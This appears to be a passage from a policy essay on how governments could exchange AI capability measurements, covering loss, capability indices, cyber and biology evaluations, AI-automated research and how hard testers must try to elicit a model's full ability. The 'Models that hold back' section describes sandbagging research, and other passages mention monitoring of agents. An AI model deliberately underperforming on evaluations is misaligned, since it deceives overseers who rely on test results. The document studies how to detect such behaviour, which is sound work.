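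Pachocki supports the measure by arguing that a model that predicts text better can also compress it better, and that surprising new abilities mainly come from progress in compression. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" once losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, and proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal at length, including Pachocki's admission about the next abilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A state that learned that its rival had reached a loss of 0.69 would therefore know that the rival's model was better, but not which new abilities it had.

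Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the release, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as the basis for a limit.

The most important of them is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the pairs:

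| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but index values of 130, 133 and 140.

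OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A rival that saw only these losses would have concluded that OpenAI had made almost no progress, even though it introduced models that reason at length before answering during those years.

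Ivanov measured the effect independently in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and run. Newer models scored higher on Epoch AI's index than older ones with the same loss, and this improvement at equal loss accounted for roughly half of the progress among the best open models. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models. If so, declaring only a model's loss would leave out about half of the progress a rival wants to know about.

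According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. They could then stay on the permitted side of a limit while giving up almost nothing. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to game than most measures, but accepts that a developer could easily sabotage it on a known text.

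Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to make progress because it can teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would therefore track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

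Using loss as a measure risks pushing companies towards reinforcement learning only if states set a limit on it. If states merely exchanged loss figures, developers would have no new reason to change how they train. Loss would still be a poor choice for the only number in a declaration, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. It could be useful alongside an index value, since the two together would show roughly how much of a model's ability came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

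### Making two companies' losses comparable

OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves don't show which company has the better pretrained models. Each company used its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens, so Kaplan warns against comparing the curves' levels. Only their shapes are comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A rival could learn from the shape of a company's curve that its progress had sped up.

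A tokenizer is the software that splits text into tokens, and loss is normally averaged over tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces gives the model more predictions to make, many of them easy. After "choco", for example, "late" is almost certain.

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text, which is about 1,000 English characters:

| | Company A | Company B |
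| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Average loss per token | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Total loss | 225 | 230 |
| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.230 |

Company B's model appears 20% better per token but is slightly worse at predicting the text. Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day of Pachocki's proposal. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look considerably closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for this was easy. The adjustment may be needed even within OpenAI's series, since Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve doesn't correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

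The adjustment is to add up the loss over the whole text and divide by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the total is meaningful because, when divided by the natural logarithm of 2, it is the smallest number of bits in which someone with the model could store the text and recover it exactly.

A shared test text is harder to arrange. Both companies measure loss on private code, and some code is much more predictable than other code. A company whose programmers write long, repetitive configuration files will record lower losses than one whose code is dense and varied, even if their models are equally good. The companies can't simply swap test texts, because the texts are trade secrets and a rival could train on any text it received.

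Two states could avoid this by using text that neither model can have seen. Ivanov measured loss per unit of text on web pages, code and other material published after the models' training data ended, and found similar results for all three kinds of text. States could agree in advance to use, for example, everything that certain newspapers and public code collections publish during a particular week, and run their models on it soon afterwards.

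A rival would normally have no way to check the answer by repeating the measurement. Ivanov could measure these losses because the models were available to download, but companies with closed models seldom let outsiders use the version from before the later training.

### What the size of a gap means

Suppose two states settle all this and declare index values of 150 and 160. The researcher Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability supports treating that gap as a quantity, or saying that it is twice as large as a gap of 5. On a scale with meaningful intervals, such as Celsius, one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. AI measures can show that one model is better than another, but one extra point may stand for a small improvement in one part of the scale and a huge one in another.

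The formula determines the sizes of the gaps between scores on the index. With a slope of 0.1, an increase from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as 10 points, and an increase from 50% to 88% counts as 20. The test results don't show that the second improvement is really twice as large. Epoch AI uses this S-shaped curve because it is the usual choice, but other curves would fit about as well and give different gaps. The method also assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which Lewis doubts. Benchmark writers target tasks that current models can almost do, so a change in the benchmarks could look like a change in the models.

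Lewis's objection also applies to time horizons, even though they have real units. The estimated time horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, this increase exceeds all earlier AI progress combined, but it is also an increase of about one and a quarter doublings. Both measures are correct, and the data can't show which is closer to growth in ability. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but doesn't change in proportion to it.

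Lewis is right that these numbers don't measure amounts of general ability. A difference in index scores still predicts how far apart two models will be on particular benchmarks, and a longer horizon still means success on longer tasks of a certain kind. But a government would be wrong to treat a 10-point lead as an amount of military or economic advantage.

Even if states used the scores only to rank models, a rival could learn a good deal. A state could declare that its best model ranks above one open-weight model (a model whose trained parameters are public) and below another. The rival could then download both open-weight models and run any test on them, including its own secret ones. This would probably tell the rival more than a score of 152 alone.

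States can also use a ranking of models to measure a lead in months. If both states report when they first surpassed the same reference model, and one did in March and the other in October of the same year, the lead at that level was seven months. A lead in months has a well-defined unit and doesn't depend on how far apart two models are on any index.

A ranking is least informative at the top. Once a state's best model is ahead of every public reference, the declaration shows only that it is better than all of them, and the rival must guess by how much, which is what it most wants to know. Close results are also unreliable, because two models with overlapping margins of error may really be in the opposite order. And a general ranking can hide the ability that a rival worries about most. The model in second place overall might be the best in the world at cyberattacks, and neither state would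 learn this from an index, a time horizon or a loss.

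## Scores for dangerous abilities

A state worried about its rival's hacking could ask directly how the rival's best model does on simulated cyberattacks. Such tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns cyberattacks, biology and the automation of AI research.

Unlike an index value, which has meaning only on its own scale, the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation usually describes something that happened. It may be a success rate, such as the share of attempts in which a model broke into a test network, or the difference in performance between people with and without AI help, which researchers call uplift. Companies also publish judgements about whether a model has reached a threshold they wrote down beforehand.

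### Cyberattacks

On December 1, 2026, the British government's AI testing body published results from its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build for models to attack. This one, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with strong security, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had left a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a way in that the builders had not intended. They spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute tested three OpenAI models:

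| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

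The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real security team might well notice an intruder over 15 hours. A declared success rate of 100% would therefore overstate the danger to a well-guarded company, though it's hard to say by how much.

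Test results meant for a rival government should come from tests with the safeguards switched off, because a state could probably get an unrestricted version of a model built on its own territory. Estimates of what criminals can do with the public version require tests with the safeguards on. A declaration would therefore have to state which version the testers used. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards.

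Even so, models are improving quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on an industrial control range that no earlier model had completed.

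With so few attempts, chance matters a lot. A model with a true success rate of 45% would score 3 or fewer out of 10 about a quarter of the time, and 6 or more about as often. So the newer version of Mythos Preview may have been no better on that range than the older one. Chance can't explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors on Zero Energy, but even 12 out of 12 doesn't prove that a model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would score 12 out of 12 in about one of every 15 sets of 12 attempts.

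Long attacks also make scores jump. If an attack has 32 steps and a model must get each one right on the first try, a 95% success rate per step gives it a 19% chance of finishing, while a 99% rate gives it a 72% chance. A modest improvement in skill can therefore take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding, and a rival state that had seen only failures would get little warning.

Tests with many separate challenges show gradual progress better. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, but a rival could have seen from these results that it already solved 15% of Irregular's challenges.

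OpenAI uses results like these to judge whether a model has reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also does so if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level. The institute later said that its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models.

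A state could declare "we cannot rule it out" earlier and with less testing than "it has reached the threshold", but a cautious developer might make the first declaration about a model that turned out to be harmless. An agreement would have to specify which of these two findings a state must report. It would also have to define "many" and "hardened", or two honest governments could give different answers about the same model.

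### Help with biology

An AI model can attack a computer network by itself, but in biology a person has to do the laboratory work. Researchers therefore measure how much a model helps people in biology by comparing them with a control group.

The research organisation Active Site measured this with a trial in a real laboratory. It ran the trial because AI had started to beat experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post one of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026). But nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

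Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five people).

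These results surprised many experts, who had expected AI to help more. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better in 16 of 17 comparisons, though not by a statistically significant margin. From their modelling, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that AI helped people through the intermediate steps. Some participants also used the models badly. The METR post notes that 40% never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the mistake.

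A study of computer-based tasks had quite different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Despite the models' safeguards, novices with AI did better than those with only the internet and also outperformed experts.

These two findings are compatible, since someone can solve a problem on a screen and still fail in the laboratory for lack of practice. But a government could declare only the result that suited it, choosing the laboratory result to look harmless or the computer result to raise the alarm. An agreement on biology would therefore have to specify the type of study, and probably the kind of participant too. The laboratory trial tested novices, so it can't show how much AI would help a team of trained biologists, which is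 the more worrying case if the rival is a state.

Such trials are also slow. The METR post reports that the project cost $1.9 million, which a government can easily afford, but took a team of four over a year. Companies released four new frontier models during the project, and the models used in it are now well behind the best. The post proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check whether the quicker benchmarks can be trusted in between. States could adopt that schedule, but the figures they exchanged would often describe models that their users had already replaced.

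### AI that does AI research

A company whose models do much of its research could improve them faster and faster, and a rival state might notice only after falling far behind. People might also lose track of what the models were doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

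In September 2026, the company published some of that evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the research figure:

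1. It sampled work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026, and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.
2. It sorted these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Its model Claude studied how people and AI carried out the tasks.
4. A separate Claude grader rated them on a six-level scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

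In August, AI "led" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that AI did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion actions its agents attempted in August. This low rate is hard to interpret because it could mean the agents behaved well or the system missed many actions it should have blocked.

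The 26% figure is open to doubt because Claude rated its own contribution. If it wrongly counted one in ten of the tasks on which AI only collaborated, about 7 of the 26 percentage points would be a mistake. Such errors are a weaker explanation for the increase since February if the same grader rated both months, because they would have inflated February's figure too. But outsiders can't check either figure without the internal records. If a Chinese company had its own model rate its researchers' work, a score of 26% might mean something entirely different.

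Asking people instead of a model also has problems. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data, which would help more than a better survey.

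METR has already done something similar, though it studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than who did the work. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

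Even with that access, METR and Anthropic did not fully agree about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A rival told that the factor was "below two" would react very differently from one told that it was 1.97, although both descriptions are correct.

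### What each kind of score gives away

A dangerous-capability score measures a model's ability to cause a harm that both states might want to prevent. If each learned that its models could break into hardened company networks for under $200, both would have reason to protect hospitals and power stations from criminals using similar models. An index can't support this sort of cooperation, because neither state could use a 10-point increase to work out what to defend.

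The same score can advertise a state's offensive capability. If the British government reports that an American company's model breaks into hardened networks every time, the report is a warning, but it is closer to a threat when a state says this about its own model. The score may also expose the state's weaknesses. If testers copied the security arrangements of real ministries, a rival could infer from a high success rate that those ministries were vulnerable to a model of that quality.

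A state might have to share a test to explain its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Only the newer version still distinguishes between strong models, but a government would be more reluctant to share it because many computers probably still have those flaws.

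A general index reveals less about any one threat and more about who leads, which may be the more sensitive information for a leading company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can also infer surprisingly little about practical use from the index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organization tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

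Which content is better depends on what the states want to do with it:

| Purpose | Suitable content |
| --- | --- |
| Learn who leads overall | General index |
| Prepare defences against criminals and terrorists | Success rates and uplift results |
| Trigger an agreed step, such as urgent talks | Threshold judgement |
| Notice early that a rival is pulling away | Growth of an index, and the share of research that AI leads |

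The best argument for declaring both an index value and scores for dangerous abilities is that each would be a check on the other. Suppose other models with an index value of 155 solve about 40% of a set of cyber tasks, and a state declares a model with the same value that solves 5%. Its rival would suspect that the testers hadn't tried hard. The model might be weak at hacking, but the state would have to explain the low score, and it would know this before declaring it.

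The argument against declaring either is that the scores would reassure nobody. Both leading states have strong models, so both would declare high scores, and a defence ministry that learns its rival can break into hardened networks will ask for money to do the same. Governments could instead tell each other who may use models without safeguards and how they protect them from theft. That would reduce a danger they share without revealing how strong the models are.

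For cyberattacks, the case against exchanging scores looks stronger, because both governments want this ability and would treat each other's scores as military information. The share of research that AI leads mostly shows which state is ahead, so the leading state would be as reluctant to declare it as it would a capability index. Biology trials with novices are the best candidate for an exchange. Neither government gains anything if amateurs can produce a virus, and the results reveal almost nothing about what either country's scientists can do. The two governments could keep the figures confidential, as the United States and Russia did with each other's telemetry, so that a high score didn't encourage anyone to try to make a virus.

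## Why a score is a lower bound, and how hard testers must try

When a model breaks into a test network, the testers know that it can, but they learn much less when it fails. The model may lack the skill, or it may have run out of time, refused to help, failed on purpose, or forgotten its earlier work because of badly configured software. A state that receives a low score from another state will therefore wonder how hard the testers tried.

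Testers need to check successes too. On an exam with four options per question, guessing alone earns about 25%. A model may also have seen the answers in training or found a loophole in the scoring, and luck can raise a score slightly above the model's true rate. But once testers have ruled these out, a success is solid evidence that the model has the ability, more solid than a failure can ever be that it lacks it.

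The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers recorded and the best score the same model could have reached. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody knows the best possible score. Testers discover a gap only when someone gets a higher score from the same model.

### What repeated attempts do to a score

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so it has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once. With 22 attempts, the chance of solving it at least once is 90%.

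These extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct answer. A hacker knows immediately which of ten attempts got into the network. A person with ten protocols for growing a virus, one of them correct, might need months in a laboratory to find out which one works. If they could try only one, their chance of success would still be 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that scores 10% on a benchmark might have a 10% chance on every task, or it might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest. Ten attempts per task would raise the score to about 65% in the first case and leave it at 10% in the second, and a test with one attempt per task can't distinguish the two cases.

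Real models are somewhere in between. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had an open-weight model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and with 250 attempts it produced at least one correct fix for 56%. If every bug had been equally hard, 30 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them.

Some published scores already count several attempts. The software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on part of SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on 70% of single attempts would get the same score, and its government could truthfully declare either 70% or 99.2%.

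### When the test setup gets in the way

The clearest recent case of weak elicitation involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games turn by turn and must work out the rules and the goal by itself. The score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people need, rather than just counting the games solved.

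At first the best models scored under 1%. The foundation studied 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed the low scores to three recurring mistakes. That was a reasonable reading of the runs, but the test software also contributed to the low scores.

OpenAI became suspicious when its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%, although it had already settled a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the test software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its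 own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages instead of deleting them. The score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of later models found even larger gaps. ARC Prize now publishes results from two setups. In the standard one, every model gets the same simple software and keeps only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, the model can also use the memory features its developer built for it.

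| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the other two from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's own *Results* table also lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, with the date November 17.

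GPT-6 Astra's best adapted run scored higher than its best standard run and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. Fixing the memory helped more than increasing the reasoning. The model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% in the standard setup with reasoning at the maximum.

ARC Prize defends publishing both scores because the standard score shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapted score shows how well a model does with the features designed for it. A state that wants to know what its rival's model can do should care more about the adapted score, because the rival will use the model with those features. It should never compare one model's adapted score with another's standard score. Many readers did this with GPT-6 Astra's adapted 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's standard 7.8%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s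 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. In the standard setup, the rise was still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case. Its games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves, so a model that loses that memory does much worse. On a test where the model answers each question once, the same two settings would make little or no difference. Gaps of 30 points or more are possible, but states shouldn't assume they are typical.

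### Scaffolding that nobody has built yet

Even testers who use every known technique can't use those that haven't been invented yet. In December 2025, the best commercial model working by itself, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on the older puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize (2025). An outside team had built software around a different model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, that reached 54% at about $30 per task. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls this approach a refinement loop, in which the software has the model propose an answer, gives it feedback, and lets it improve the answer over several rounds. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the models differ and the better result cost about 14 times as much. But Google could not have included the 54% score in a declaration on the day it released Gemini 3 Pro, because someone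 else built the software.

Scaffolding can also raise weak models' scores a lot. A small open-source model that plays each game by writing and running Python code won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, which ran until the end of June 2026 (ARC Prize, 2026). The team behind it, Tufa Labs, later won the year's contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard setup, though the comparison is rough because the contest has its own rules. A government that declared only its largest models would have left this system out.

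Researchers have known about such gains for years. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools, scaffolding and picking the best of several answers. They converted each gain into the extra training computation needed for the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning (a short round of further training) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

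METR tried to measure the effect on its own tasks in 2024. Its scaffolding raised GPT-4's success rate by 8 percentage points, which could have been chance. Further training by OpenAI raised the same model's success rate by 26 points, about as much as going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So in that case, outside testers who changed only the scaffolding achieved a small part of the improvement the developer could.

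The exact figures in these older estimates probably no longer apply. Developers now train models to do many things that once required clever prompts, such as reasoning step by step, so a model's score already includes some of the old gains. The results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that new gains have replaced them.

Solving this problem requires later tests and a rule like START's for raising the official figure, however hard testers try on the day of the original test.

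### Tests that are too easy

A score also understates ability when the test runs out of hard tasks. The classic example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot be much above 93%, and leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A state could declare 92% year after year while its models improved greatly.

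The same thing has happened to cyber tests. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench but scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Willison reports that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.3% on ExploitGym. A rival that saw only the ExploitBench result wouldn't know how much room for improvement was left, and wouldn't notice when the next model improved.

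On ARC-AGI-3, the standard setup now measures progress better than the adapted one, even though models score lower in it. GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% in the adapted setup, while the newer model leads by almost 8 points in the standard setup.

METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a wide margin of error because there are too few hard tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to eight hours or to 20. Harder tasks would fix this, but METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so having one person do a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can take a month off to do one.

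An agreement could deal with the ceiling by treating any score above, say, 90% as "at least 90%" and requiring a harder test within a few months. The states would need to prepare that test beforehand, since negotiating a new one might take longer than the models take to pass it.

### Models that hold back

Sandbagging means scoring below true ability on purpose. A government or a company can have a model do this. A model might also do it without being told to, for example because it recognises a test and has learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions.

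Researchers who study how to detect a model that is holding back mostly use models they have trained to do it, so that they know the right answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password.

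*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder test, led by Britain's AI Security Institute. One group built a set of models, some of which secretly underperformed, and a second group tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers imitated weaker models too well. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising but still unreliable. Prompting did not consistently bring out the hidden ability, but fine-tuning did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. The same training also raised the scores of some honest models, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

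This is fairly good news for an exchange of scores, because the states need a model's score after fine-tuning, and they can get that without accusing anyone or settling whether the model was sandbagging. The evidence has a serious limitation, though, because a model that learned by itself to hold back might respond differently from one that researchers trained to do so. The method also requires correct demonstrations, which testers may not have for tasks that no human can do.

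### An effort standard

Two states can't agree on the best possible score, but they can agree on how hard each will try to reach it. Suppose they want to exchange results on 200 cyberattack tasks. The agreement might fix seven things:

| What the states agree on | Possible rule |
| --- | --- |
| Refusals | Test a version of the model that doesn't refuse |
| Tools | Internet access, a computer to run code on, and the developer's own scaffolding |
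| Computation | Up to $2,000 per attempt |
| Attempts | Ten per task |
| Expert time | Twelve expert-weeks spent improving the setup |
| Fine-tuning | One round of training on correct solutions to similar tasks |
| Stopping | Stop when changes of three different kinds each add less than 3 points |

The numbers are only illustrations. At these limits, one full round of testing would cost at most $4 million. A government can easily afford that for its best model, but not for every model in the country.

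According to the June 2026 version of its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize marked tasks as incorrect when a model didn't produce full outputs. That is fine for a public ranking, but in a declaration, testers should count the tasks a model failed separately from those it didn't finish because it hit the spending limit. A rival with a bigger budget could turn some of the unfinished tasks into successes.

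The state should declare both the average success rate across repeated attempts and the share of tasks solved at least once. If these are 30% and 35%, the model solves most tasks either almost every time or never, and further attempts won't change much. If they are 30% and 80%, the model solves many tasks only after several tries, and an attacker who makes a hundred attempts may do better still.

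The experts should spend their twelve weeks on practice tasks, and so should anyone who fine-tunes the model. If they work on the 200 real tasks instead, they will end up tailoring the setup to those tasks, and the score will be too high. Practice tasks that differ too much from the real ones will make the score too low, so the states would have to write both sets together.

The stopping rule is the hardest part, and GPT-6 Astra's results in the standard setup show why. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort:

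| Reasoning effort | Score in the standard setup |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% |
| Low | 17.5% |
| Medium | 38.6% |
| High | 54.8% |
| Very high | 59.3% |
| Maximum | 62.7% |

The same model could reach 99.9%, but testers who tried only the first two levels would have concluded that reasoning made it worse, and stopped at 35%. Testers who tried more levels would have seen the gains shrink from 16 points to 4.5 and then to 3.4, and might have put the model's limit in the mid-60s. ARC Prize says such levelling off is common as thinking time increases. Here, the curve flattened because more reasoning couldn't make up for the lost memory.

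A plateau therefore only shows that one kind of change has stopped helping, so the rule in the table calls for several kinds, such as more computation, different scaffolding and more fine-tuning. Ideally, a second team that hasn't seen the first team's setup would make one of these changes. The threshold is 3 points because, with ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, luck moves the average by about one point, so a gain of 3 points is usually real.

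Sometimes the score is still rising when the testing budget runs out. In a study published in March 2026, the AI Security Institute raised the computation for its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Performance improved by up to 59% and had not leveled off at the highest budget. A state with such a result should declare this along with the score, and a rival might learn more from that declaration than from the score.

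### How existing protocols compare

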